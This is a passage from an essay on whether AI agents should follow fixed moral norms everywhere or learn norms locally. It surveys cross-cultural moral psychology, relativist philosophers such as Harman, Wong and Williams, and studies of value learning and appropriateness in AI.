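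A fixed list of norms would be easier to defend if people everywhere already accepted it. The largest body of evidence comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), which tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting prior possession.

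The researchers checked the prediction against ethnographies, anthropologists' written accounts of how people live, from 60 societies. Each society had to have at least 1,200 pages of description, according to a passage from Whitehouse's book *Inheritance* quoted in Vridar's *Universals of Morality Without God* (2024). The researchers looked for passages showing whether people in the society considered each behavior good or bad.

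Of 962 judgments of the seven behaviors, 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Most of the behaviors were recorded as morally good in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

This is strong evidence that people share some moral attitudes, but weaker evidence that they share norms against harm, because none of the seven behaviors is refraining from injury. A society can praise bravery in raids on its neighbors, and deference to superiors can protect a superior who beats people. Two societies could also approve of all seven behaviors but rank them differently when the behaviors conflict.

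An older survey in the study's supplement comes closer. People in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated a set of antisocial acts, and Curry and colleagues report that respondents generally agreed on how far to tolerate each act and how severely officials should punish it.

In *Does national context matter in ethical decision making?*, Spicer, Dunfee and Bailey (2004) tested hypernorms more directly by giving an ethics survey to Americans working in Russia and in the United States. The two groups gave similar answers where a hypernorm applied. Because all of them were Americans, the result shows that people can keep their moral views when they work abroad, but it doesn't establish whether Russians share those views.

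Even if everyone agreed on a norm, that would not show that the norm is correct or that everyone is bound by it. In ProSocial World (2018), a summary of the 60-society research moves from the finding that people everywhere approve of cooperation to "a common core of universal moral principles". That follows only if "universal" means that everyone holds the principles. For much of history, many societies accepted slavery, and their agreement did not make it less harmful to the people they enslaved. Agreement is still useful because an agent that keeps a widely shared norm is less likely to be forcing foreign values on anyone.

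### Whether human rights are Western

In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent it a statement written mostly by Melville Herskovits. The board questioned how such a document could apply to all human beings and not just express the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that people develop through their own culture, so respecting individuals means respecting their cultures, and that nobody had found a scientific way to rank one culture above another.

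The anthropologist Julian Steward soon objected that the board could not consistently want tolerance for every culture and also hope to restrain governments that oppressed or conquered people.

The drafting history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives some support to the charge of Western bias, but also some evidence against it. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon played leading parts, and Hansa Mehta of India successfully pressed for "all human beings" in place of "all men" in Article 1. The Declaration passed by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, but most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote. Saudi Arabia abstained, and its main objections concerned marriage and the freedom to change one's religion. The prohibition on torture was much less controversial, which suggests that the charge of Western bias has more force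 against some articles than against those on bodily harm.

The association changed its position in 1999, when its members adopted a *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. They endorsed the international human rights agreements and wanted to go further by protecting the rights of groups to their own cultures. Since then, nobody can cite the 1947 statement as the profession's settled view, though a vote among American anthropologists cannot prove that human rights are universal.

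Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, note that critics accuse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of privileging Western liberal values. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues had asked an early version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to summarize texts from several cultures. The model presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, but better preserved the values in United Nations and UNESCO documents.

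Johnson and colleagues suggest wording that many countries negotiated may resist this kind of distortion. A less flattering explanation is that the model had less to distort, if the critics are right about human rights documents, because more than 93% of its training data was in English, much of it from the United States. The study was also small and qualitative, and the model is long obsolete.

### Abstract principles and concrete rules

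Universalists face a dilemma about how specific to make their norms. Almost everybody accepts "do not hurt people without good reason", but it forbids very little, since a father who hits his son usually thinks he has a good reason. "Do not hit children" is more specific, but far fewer people accept it. Sweden banned all corporal punishment of children in 1979, and more than 60 countries have done the same, but most countries have not.

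More than 170 countries have joined the United Nations Convention against Torture, which defines torture in some detail. Governments reached such broad agreement on a concrete rule partly by leaving an opening for local law. The definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions, and a state that flogs prisoners can try to use that exclusion to defend the practice.

Universalists could also accept that cultures disagree about some harm-related norms. If hitting a child is wrong because of what it does to the child, other people's agreement is only evidence that it is wrong, and a developer may keep the norm everywhere even if some people reject it. The developer then needs a better answer to parents who ask what gives a foreign company the right to decide.

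A more modest option is to use fixed norms to forbid some conduct without treating everything else as approved. *The Enduring Potential of Justified Hypernorms* takes this approach for companies. It treats the hypernorms a company has signed up to as an outer limit and leaves the company to work out the local details with the people affected. For the family whose relative hits his children, a language model could refuse in every country to help hide the violence. Whether the family should first approach a grandmother, a teacher or the police would depend on who could protect the children there.

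## Moral relativism and the case for learning all norms locally

A language model that refuses in every country to help a family hide violence is applying a particular moral view, and a relativist would ask why that view should be the developer's. If moral norms bind people only relative to a group, the obvious policy would be to let the agent learn every norm from the people around it.

### Three claims called relativism

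Descriptive relativism is the claim that disagreements between societies' moral beliefs are deep and widespread, and matter more than whatever the societies agree on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines metaethical relativism as the view that the truth or justification of a moral judgment depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On this view, "Polygamy is wrong" could be true relative to one society and false relative to another.

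David Wong's *Moral relativism* (1998) defines normative relativism as the view that it is wrong to pass judgment on or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality.

The usual case for learning all norms locally starts from descriptive relativism, moves to metaethical relativism and ends close to normative relativism. But disagreement alone doesn't make truth relative. If two friends work out a restaurant tip in their heads and get different amounts, nobody concludes that each amount is right for the friend who got it. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023), Wong, himself a relativist, accepts that people sometimes disagree about morality because they lack evidence or hold beliefs that flatter them. A successful man may believe he succeeded on his own because he has forgotten who helped him. Wong denies only that such mistakes explain every important disagreement.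 Even if some disagreements have no rational solution, one could conclude that nobody knows the moral truth, or that there isn't any, rather than that each society has its own.

In some apparent disagreements, people are also applying the same value in different conditions. Gilbert Harman (1978) notes in *What is Moral Relativism?* that Jack ought to keep to the left side of the road in England and Mary ought to keep to the right in France, but one principle may cover both. Relativists need cases that are harder to explain this way, and Wong (1998) mentions some in *Descriptive relativism*: whether people may eat animals, what moral status a fetus has, and whether it is right to sacrifice one innocent person to save a hundred.

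Metaethical relativism also does not imply normative relativism. A metaethical relativist denies that there are objective moral truths, so she cannot hold that everyone objectively ought to tolerate other moralities. On this view, whether people ought to be tolerant depends on their society's morality. In a society of zealous missionaries, it could be true, relative to their morality, that they ought to interfere with everyone else.

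### Harman on the demands people accept

Harman defends a precise version of the idea that different moralities bind different people. He thinks there can be two people, A and B, and a moral demand such that:

1. the demand applies to A;
2. it does not apply to B, although some other moral demands do;
3. no more basic moral demand on both of them explains this, given how their situations differ.

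Jack and Mary fail the third condition, because one principle explains why they should drive on different sides.

Harman argues for this view from two premises. The first is that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, meaning that she intends to act on it, or would accept it if she knew the facts, reasoned properly and had no mental defect such as irrationality. He thinks morality differs from law in this respect, since a parking rule applies to everyone who parks on the street, even people with no reason to obey it. If a moral demand applies to someone, she has a compelling reason to act on it, which for Harman means that sound reasoning could lead her to do so. The second premise is that two rational, well-informed people can accept different moral demands "all the way down".

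Harman's example of such a difference is cruelty to animals. Typical middle-class Americans accept a demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. Relying on the philosopher Richard Brandt's study of Hopi ethics, Harman says that a typical Hopi did not accept such a strong demand, and he sees no sign that ignorance or confusion explained this.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argues elsewhere that telling someone he ought to do something implies that he has a reason that could motivate him. In Harman's view, he probably has that reason only if he has implicitly agreed with others about how to behave, so such judgments hold only among people who share the agreement.

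Harman's relativism seems to contradict itself. If a demand applies to A but not to B, something must explain the difference, and the explanation looks like a general principle that covers them both. Harman agrees that there may be such a principle, but he thinks it is a principle of rationality, not a moral one. Given what each of them already accepts, it is rational for A to accept the demand but not for B to accept it.

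Harman's argument implies that some professional killers are not subject to the moral demand not to kill, because they understand exactly what they are doing and reject that demand. Many people will find this hard to accept. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, shows a way to keep part of the argument without this result. Williams agrees that a person who breaks an obligation may have had no reason to keep it. He says that such a person has behaved badly, though not necessarily irrationally. People who blame him treat him as if he had the reason, partly because this may lead him to have it in the future.

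Harman's theory supports local learning less than it first seems to. In his sense, accepting a demand means intending to live by it, and it is at least doubtful that a delivery vehicle does that. If it doesn't, the moral demands that matter are those on the people who build and run it. An engineer in Boston who accepts that she must not endanger pedestrians is still subject to that demand after her company ships the vehicle to a town where drivers reject the demand. Harman would object only if she said those drivers were acting wrongly, because he considers it a misuse of language to judge people by a morality they don't accept.

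### Wong on more than one true morality

Wong grew up Chinese American in the Midwest, where his European American friends seemed much less burdened by family duties than he was. His mother told him she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought people had to earn happiness by meeting their responsibilities, and he half agreed with her.

Wong finds the same conflict in the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a girl in China learns about privacy from a visiting Chinese American relative and then objects to her mother opening her mail. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to know what is happening in her daughter's life. Wong thinks people on both sides of such conflicts often recognize the same values, here family closeness and personal freedom, but rank them differently.

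According to the review of *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong explains this by the purpose of morality. He thinks morality serves to promote social cooperation and individual flourishing, and that human nature limits how it can do so. People are selfish as well as kind, so a morality that relied on pure altruism would fail, and every adequate morality needs some norm of returning good for good. People also have to learn to set priorities and act on them. They learn this largely from whoever raises them, so an adequate morality must support relationships like those in a family.

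Several moralities could meet these conditions, but not all. Wong concludes that there is more than one true morality but that a society cannot make a morality true just by adopting it. This view, which he calls pluralistic relativism, avoids the common objection that relativists must approve of any society, however cruel.

Universalists can accept all these facts about human nature and still hold that there is one true morality, which permits different arrangements in different circumstances. Wong answers that the universal limits leave important priorities open, and that a group has to settle many of them together because cooperation would break down if everyone chose separately. On his view, the group's choice helps determine which moral statements are true for its members. The reviewer thinks the facts make Wong's view plausible but do not rule out the alternatives.

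Wong's theory applies to the case of the Indonesian man whom ChatGPT advised to put his own preferences first in a family dispute. An adviser that gave family more weight in Jakarta and autonomy more weight in Ohio could be right in both places. That would not mean the adviser could recommend silence about a relative who beats his children. Wong thinks children need their caretakers' help to become people who can run their own lives, and a morality that let caretakers terrorize them would serve that need badly.

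### Williams on distance

Williams criticized both moral objectivism and most forms of relativism, but he thought relativism was right about outlooks distant enough from our own, a view he called the relativism of distance. For example, nobody today could live as a medieval samurai without losing touch with reality. Williams called a meeting with such an outlook a notional confrontation and thought it inappropriate to describe the outlook as just or unjust. He thought moral judgment was appropriate in a real confrontation, where people could actually take up the other outlook.

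The argument for Williams's form of relativism is hard to pin down. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on Williams, traces the argument to a 1974 paper, finds that he hardly changed it in later work, and complains that it is "seriously compressed in the wrong place". Critics ask why being unable to adopt the samurai's outlook should stop people from calling it unjust.

Even if Williams was right, his relativism doesn't help the case for learning all norms locally. An AI agent works among living people, whose outlooks are real options for one another. The engineer from Boston could start rolling through stop signs tomorrow, and the local drivers could start stopping fully. Williams also thought that people need help only some of the time, but that all the time they "need not to be killed, assaulted, or arbitrarily interfered with".

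### An agent that learns values as a child does

In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), Oliveira, Li and colleagues propose that an AI agent should learn the moral code of the community it works in by observing people, as a child does. They think a universal moral code for AI is difficult or even impossible to construct because cultures define morality differently. In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), adults answered questions about moral scenarios, whereas Oliveira and colleagues want the agent to watch what people do. One advantage is that an agent that keeps watching could adapt as the community's values change.

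They tested the idea with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup. The 300 participants all lived in the United States; 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. Each played one-minute rounds next to a cook controlled by the computer. In the first round, the participant had the better side of the kitchen, where the onions were close to the stove. The other cook had to walk further and signaled for help. The participant could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two sides, but this left her less time to make her own soups, and each soup she delivered earned her ten points.

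Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. Oliveira and colleagues had predicted that Latino participants would share more, based on earlier research describing Latino Americans as more collectivist. But sharing varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing.

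The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which resembles the method of inferring constraints from demonstrations but infers a reward function, a formula that scores each situation. They cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her own pot or on the shared counter. In 476 of them she shared it. To compare the reward functions, they calculated

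sharing ratio = average reward while sharing an onion / average reward while cooking with it.

The program trained on Latino participants had a higher ratio than the one trained on White participants, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts that changed how much effort it took to share.

So a program can learn a modest difference in generosity and apply it in a slightly different kitchen, but that is much less than learning a community's moral code. Nobody in the game could get hurt, and Oliveira and colleagues say that altruism is desirable in all cultures. The two groups may have acted on a shared value to different degrees, which a universalist could readily accept.

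Oliveira and colleagues also trained a program only on sequences in which people kept their onions, and it had the lowest sharing ratio of all. The method reproduces generosity or selfishness depending on whose behavior the program is trained on, so Olson's objection about luck applies here too. The comparison with a child is also only partly apt. Children hear reasons as well as seeing examples, they argue with their parents, and some grow up to reject what they learned, but nothing in this method would let a program do the same.

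### Appropriateness without relativism

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also want AI to fit its surroundings, but they start from the practical question of how people can live together. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think people in any society go on wanting different things. They reject the idea that people share some deep goal and disagree only through misunderstanding. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a common sense of what is appropriate. If Leibo and colleagues are right, trying to align AI with a single set of values may mean that one group imposes its values on others.

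Like Li and colleagues, they define a norm by other people's reactions. The norm may be one that nobody can put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. Like IEEE, they expect norms to vary with the setting. For example, a writing assistant for a fantasy game should be able to describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten.

None of this requires moral truth to be relative. A universalist could agree that people dislike an agent that stands too close and that several conversational distances would be acceptable. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that a shared sense of appropriateness can stabilize bad behavior. Under their definition, halting at a stop sign is inappropriate in a place where drivers honk at anyone who does it. The developers of a self-driving car then have reason to expect trouble if it halts there, but they still have to decide whether to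 accept that trouble. Their decision should depend partly on whether pedestrians are among the people who are trying to live together.

### Which group counts as local

Oliveira and colleagues trained separate programs on White and Latino Americans, who live in the same country and often in the same towns. A single program trained on everyone would have learned from people who shared about 0.18 onions per soup. The researchers could also have divided the participants by gender. Men shared more than women in the first round, and the researchers report that this effect was twice the size of the difference between the two cultural groups. An agent trained on local behavior could therefore learn several different levels of generosity from the same 300 people, depending on how its developers grouped them.

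Relativists face the same problem with people. A person can belong to a religion, a nationality and an ethnic group whose values conflict. If a woman's church condemns abortion and her country's prevailing morality permits it, a relativist needs a way to decide which standard applies to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that choosing the relevant group is itself a moral question, and that there is no objective way to divide the world into such groups.

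The problem is worse for an AI agent because it has no native group. Suppose a woman who grew up in Jakarta and now lives in Amsterdam asks an American company's assistant to write her uncle in Indonesia a letter refusing to lend him money. The assistant could follow the norms of Jakarta, Amsterdam or the company's headquarters, and each has some connection to the letter.

Philosophers distinguish two forms of metaethical relativism that bear on this choice. According to agent relativism, the relevant standards are those of the person whose action is in question. This gives a fairly clear answer for a Spaniard who has always lived in Spain, but not for the assistant, which learned from text written in many countries and acts for users in many more. One could assign it to the woman's group because it writes on her behalf, or to the developers' group because they decided how it would write,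 but agent relativism doesn't settle which.

Appraiser relativism, the more common view, ties the truth of a moral judgment to the standards of the person making it, so it does not by itself require the delivery vehicle to follow local norms. The engineer in Boston, a local driver and a pedestrian each judge the vehicle by their own standards. If the engineer's standards forbid rolling stops, then relative to them the vehicle ought to halt, and the driver's different standards do not make that false. She has a moral reason to defer to him only if her own standards include deferring to local people.

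Harman's idea of an implicit agreement doesn't settle the matter either. A company and a town it has just entered may have agreed on little more than a permit. If the company's lawyers negotiated that permit with a few officials, less powerful residents may have accepted it because they saw no alternative, and it is hard to see why such an agreement would have moral authority over them.

If developers decide that an agent should take its norms from the place where it is deployed, the rule "do as the locals do" is itself a fixed norm of theirs, which the agent keeps everywhere. Harman similarly doubts that the principle that it is wrong for people to do what their society's moral principles forbid is a version of relativism, because it looks like a moral principle that could apply to everyone. Some communities would reject the developers' rule. For example, members of a religious community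 might expect one another to say a certain prayer before meals and be offended to hear it from a robot.

### Tolerance, reformers and dissenters

Many people find relativism attractive because they value tolerance. Wong once argued that relativism supports tolerance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. His argument starts from the principle that people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them if those others were rational and well informed. This principle rules out more interference if metaethical relativism is true, because some people could know all the facts, reason perfectly and still have no grounds in their own morality for accepting the justification. The obvious objection is that the argument works only for people who already accept the principle, and a relativist can't assume that everybody must accept it.

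Wong's later answer relies on the part of his theory that isn't relative. He argues that because serious disagreements will never disappear, any adequate morality has to include what he calls accommodation. This means living peacefully with people who hold other moral views, learning from them, and compromising with them where possible. A company that deploys thousands of agents on other people's streets and phones has good reason to take this seriously.

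But tolerance, in the sense philosophers usually discuss here, means not interfering. It limits what an agent may do to stop a harmful practice, but it doesn't require the agent to take part, and an agent can refuse to take part without interfering. If the agent selling hospital scanners refuses to send the official a watch, its competitors can still send theirs. A vehicle that halts at stop signs interferes slightly by delaying the drivers behind it. An assistant that reported a violent relative to the police against the family's wishes would interfere much more, and its developers would need a correspondingly stronger justification.

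Another difficulty is that if a society's norms determine what is right there, reformers who challenge those norms seem to be wrong by definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports the complaint that relativists have no basis for condemning slavery in a slave society, since it is just according to that society's norms. Most relativists deny that moral criticism needs a standard outside every society. They can also say that what is right depends on what a society's fundamental standards imply, which most of its members may be mistaken about. Americans who opposed slavery before the Civil War could argue from values that their opponents already professed, but it is less clear that every moral reform has worked this way.

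An agent that learns only from conduct can't use this reply. A program that watched Virginia planters in 1850 would have recorded how they treated the people they enslaved, but it couldn't have learned from those records that the planters were betraying their own principles. To learn that, it would have had to study people's arguments, including those of enslaved people, and judge whose were better. It would then be doing moral reasoning as well as learning local norms.

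Cultures also contain a lot of disagreement that never turns into reform. Suppose 70% of the drivers in a town roll through stop signs at 8 kilometers per hour and the other 30% halt. The average speed is 5.6 kilometers per hour, which nobody drives. A vehicle that copied the average would annoy the drivers who roll through and alarm those who halt. Copying the majority would avoid this, but it would treat the minority's view of safety as an error only because fewer people hold it.

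The reviewer of *Natural Moralities* challenges Wong with the example of a few Confucian families in the United States. Wong says that a group's accepted norms help to determine which of its members' moral statements are true, so the families seem to be mistaken merely because most Americans are more individualistic. Wong can answer that the families also belong to the Confucian tradition, and that their values are correct relative to it. The reviewer then asks what is true for people who belong to groups with conflicting norms. If each person's mix of memberships sets a separate standard, the theory comes close to subjectivism, on which moral truth is relative to the individual. An agent designed on that basis would have to learn a different morality for every user, and it would still have to deal with the other people its actions affect.

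### What a relativist can keep fixed

A designer who accepts relativism can still have an AI agent keep some norms everywhere, though her reasons will depend on which kind of relativism she accepts. Wong's modest version (2018) holds that a morality is true or justified only if it serves morality's functions well enough, which rules out some moralities everywhere. The philosopher David Copp sets more definite limits. He holds that a society's moral code is justified if the society would be rationally required to choose it, and that this choice depends mostly on basic needs all societies share, such as maintaining their population and system of cooperation. He therefore expects every justified code to promote people's needs for survival, self-respect and friendship, though the codes will differ in other ways.

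A designer persuaded by Wong or Copp could have an agent refuse everywhere to help people kill, enslave or torture one another, and probably also to help conceal serious violence against a child. But these limits are broad, as Wong intends, and may not settle cases such as lightly smacking a child or rolling through a stop at an empty crossing. In such cases she could have the agent adapt to local practice, or keep a stricter rule on the ground that the person at risk never accepted the local one.

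A designer who agrees with Harman has no list of limits that every morality must respect. She can still act on her own morality, much as a vegetarian cook can refuse to prepare meat abroad without thinking her hosts are wrong to eat it. If she accepts a demand not to endanger pedestrians, she can refuse in every country to build a vehicle that endangers them. She can also keep norms from human rights agreements or lists of hypernorms if she accepts them herself. But she cannot claim that local drivers who reject those norms with full understanding are doing wrong.

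Neither designer can defend learning all norms locally as neutral, because somebody at the company still has to decide which people the agent watches and whose disapproval it takes into account.

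## Does harm separate universal norms from local ones?

Under the two-part rule, an agent keeps harm-related norms everywhere and adapts the others. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to argue that ordinary people, including small children, sort norms in much this way. If he was right, developers could learn which norms to keep everywhere by asking people a few questions. Other researchers have since asked people such questions about whippings, cut-up flags and dead pets, and the answers are much harder to sort that way.

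### Turiel's theory

The moral/conventional distinction is the claim that people judge harm-related norms to be general and independent of authority, and conventions to be local and changeable by authority. Turiel thought children discover this difference for themselves. A girl who sees one pupil hit another can imagine the scene without the blow and notice that the victim would be better off. If she sees a boy wearing jeans to school and imagines him in his uniform instead, nobody is better off, so the only thing wrong with the jeans is that the school has a rule against them.

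Psychologists test the theory with an interview called the moral/conventional task. The interviewer describes someone breaking a norm and then asks about four things:

1. Seriousness: was it wrong, and how wrong?
2. Authority: would it still be wrong if, say, the teacher said there was no rule against it?
3. Generality: would it be wrong in other countries and at other times?
4. Justification: why is it wrong?

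Turiel and his followers expected two patterns of answers. If a breach hurts someone, treats her unjustly or violates her rights, people would call it serious, wrong whatever the teacher says and wrong everywhere, and would give that harm, injustice or violation as their reason. If it does none of these things, they would call it less serious and authority-dependent, meaning that the norm would no longer bind if the authority withdrew it. They would also accept that people elsewhere may do things differently, and would justify the norm by citing the local rule or the smooth running of the school.

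Early studies found both packages in children as young as three and a half, and in adults of many nationalities and religions. But Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) point out in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that nearly all the harmful acts in these studies were things children do in a schoolyard, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. One researcher used the same kind of example with psychopathic murderers in prison.

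The questions look useful for the delivery vehicle. Most people would presumably agree that keeping right is fine where the law requires it and that running over a child is wrong everywhere. The method will work on less obvious norms only if people give the conventional answers when nobody gets hurt and the moral answers when somebody does.

### Wrongs without a victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, looked for acts that people condemn even though they hurt nobody. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poorer northeast. In each city they compared a richer and a poorer community, with 30 adults and 30 children from each community. The richer adults were university students. In Porto Alegre the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other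 manual workers in the homes of participating students.

In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a car kills a family's dog and the family cooks and eats it. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it for dinner. Only adults heard the chicken story, and the Philadelphia school board would not let the researchers read the kissing story to public-school children. For comparison, everyone also heard about a girl who hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats with his hands.

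One of the two most important questions was whether anyone should stop or punish the person in the story. For the other, the interviewer described one country where people often do what that person did and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. The percentages below are averages over the five stories about offensive but apparently harmless acts.

| City | Adults | Wrong in any country | Someone should stop or punish it |
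|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | Poorer | 70% | 63% |
| Recife | Students | 26% | 35% |
| Porto Alegre | Poorer | 64% | 57% |
| Porto Alegre | Students | 29% | 34% |
| Philadelphia | Poorer | 63% | 63% |
| Philadelphia | Students | 14% | 19% |

Students in Philadelphia had more in common with students in Brazil than with their poorer neighbors. Eighty percent of the poorer Philadelphians wanted someone to stop or punish the family that ate its dog, compared with 10% of the students. The researchers found the poorer group outside a McDonald's near the university and the students on a campus walkway. Money may not explain the difference, because the two groups also differed in race, religion and schooling.

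Some groups hardly used the idea of a convention. Among the poorer children in Recife, all 30 thought that pushing a boy off a swing was wrong in any country, and 87% thought the same about breaking the uniform rule and 80% about eating with one's hands. In a warm-up before the questions, the interviewer had explained to them that some customs can properly differ between countries.

Perhaps these people thought that someone did get hurt. When Haidt and colleagues asked about this, adults mentioned possible harm in 38% of cases. Usually they meant harm to the person in the story, such as guilt or an illness from the chicken, and they mentioned another victim in only 13% of cases. The researchers then kept only the answers of people who saw no harm in a story and would have been bothered to witness it. The gap between communities remained. In Porto Alegre, for instance, poorer adults said the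 act was wrong in any country in 79% of their remaining answers, compared with 28% for students.

Kelly and colleagues list other studies with similar results. On most questions, children in traditional Arab villages in Israel treated mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name as moral violations. American college students thought some disgusting table manners were wrong even if an authority allowed them, but not wrong everywhere, so people's answers about the same act can mix the moral and conventional patterns.

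Pushing a child off a swing was the clearest case of harm in the interview, yet only half the students in Recife and two thirds of those in Philadelphia said it was wrong in every country. The question presented the pushing as another country's custom, so the students may have been reluctant to criticize it.

### Harms that people accept when someone allows them

Kelly and colleagues tested whether people would give the moral answers about harms that adults inflict. Their online "Four Minute Morality Survey" received 1,635 complete responses. Participants each read one scenario, answered whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. They then read a version with one circumstance changed and answered again.

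In one scenario, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal either both forbid spanking or both allow it. In another scenario, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, leaving many with injuries that last a week or more. He acts either against orders or with his superiors' approval.

Every participant judged both versions, so the difference between the two percentages is the minimum share who changed their answer. For spanking, 44% said it was OK when the authorities allowed it, and at most 5% could have said so in both versions. At least 39% of participants therefore thought that permission made an otherwise wrong spanking acceptable.

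| Act | OK when allowed | OK when forbidden | Smallest share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% | 49% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% | 38% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% | 39% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% | 16% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% | 14% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% | 10% |

Time also made a difference. In one pair of stories, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. Stich, Fessler and Kelly (2009) report in *On the Morality of Harm* that about 50% of participants accepted the whipping when it happened 300 years ago, and about 10% when it happened on a modern ship. The gap was much smaller for slavery, which 11% said was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues had included these stories partly because Harman and Williams had suggested that people may not apply all their moral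 rules to distant societies.

The researchers also tested the philosopher Shaun Nichols's proposal that strong feelings make people treat a norm as general. Seventy-four percent of participants accepted a foreign people's custom of eating parts of dead relatives at funerals, but only 56% accepted it among a group of Northern Californians. If the custom disgusted participants, that did not stop many of them from making an exception for foreigners.

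The participants were volunteers who found the survey on psychology websites and Craigslist. Their average age was 28, and about 84% lived in the United States, so the percentages don't describe any country's population. In all but three of the scenarios, answers also depended significantly on which version a participant read first, and Kelly and colleagues could not say why. They combined the two orders, which balances this effect but doesn't remove it, so the 44% figure still depends partly on the order of the versions.

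Also, when Ms. Williams spanks the boy against orders, she both hurts him and disobeys the law. A participant who sees nothing wrong with spanking could object only to the disobedience, and would drop that objection once the principal gave permission. Many participants may have had no rule against harming a child they thought deserved it, so they may not have broken any rule of their own against harm.

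### Unjust harm

In *The morality of harm*, Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) based their defense of Turiel on this point. They thought Kelly and colleagues had used harms that many people consider justified, such as punishment and military training. In their revised theory, if people think a harmful act involves injustice or violates someone's rights, they treat it as wrong everywhere, regardless of what an authority says.

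This change seems necessary in any case. Haidt and colleagues mention dentistry, initiation rites and justified punishment as harms that people can regard as morally correct.

When Sousa and colleagues repeated five of the scenarios, the share of people who went from "not OK" to "OK" was often smaller than in the original study. It was 16% instead of 41% for the whipping 300 years ago, and 3% instead of 17.5% for the whipping with permission. The results were the same in both studies for military trainees and nearly the same for prisoners.

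Stich and colleagues replied that these results supported their position. They had set out to refute the claim that people give the moral answers whenever they recognize that a breach hurts someone. They had deliberately included harmful acts that people might condemn for some other reason, and in both studies many participants who condemned such an act later accepted it.

They also argued that the revised theory explains less than it seems to, because some rights are local. A 15-year-old who passed the test had a right to a driver's license in New Zealand but not in India, and New Zealand's parliament could raise the age. People who know this will not think that every violation of a right is wrong everywhere. Sousa and colleagues could reply that they meant only rights that hold everywhere (universal) and that no authority can remove (inalienable). The theory would then predict only that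 people reason consistently, because anyone who thinks an act violates such a right must, to be consistent, say that it is wrong everywhere and whatever the principal allows. The same would be true of harmless acts. Someone who believed in a universal right to a decent burial would judge neglecting a grave in the same way.

This seems right as a point about logic. Sousa and Piazza (2014), in *Harmful transgressions qua moral transgressions*, developed a more modest version of the theory, which they later described as a claim about injustice and basic rights. It is still an empirical question whether people in different societies regard the same harms as violations of basic rights. Researchers could investigate this by asking people about harms that almost nobody would try to justify.

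### How far condemnation weakens with distance

Daniel Fessler, an anthropologist who had worked on the internet survey, used such harms in a much broader study. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), he and his colleagues visited a Tsimane' community in Bolivia, a Shuar community in Ecuador, Yasawa Island in Fiji, Karo Batak farmers in Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Melanesia, a town in western Ukraine and two cities in California. At each site they interviewed 30 to 49 people about seven acts, including a rape and a man beating his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had approved of it, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

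The researchers were testing a hypothesis they call moral parochialism. Condemning someone takes effort and can provoke retaliation, while the main benefit is a better reputation among one's neighbors. If evolution shaped moral judgment under these conditions, people should condemn an act less strongly when it happened long ago or far away, or when local leaders approve of it. People in all seven societies did judge distant acts less wrong. Approval by an authority had a statistically significant effect in four societies and a similar but nonsignificant one in the other three.

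Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalyzed the same data and counted how often people who had called an act bad kept calling it bad. Depending on the society and the question, 77% to 98% of these judgments stayed on the bad side of the scale, and 56% to 83% did not soften at all. Piazza and Sousa concluded that parochial answers came from a small minority, and suggested that some of this minority may have assumed that the authority knew something they didn't, such as a good reason for the man's violence.

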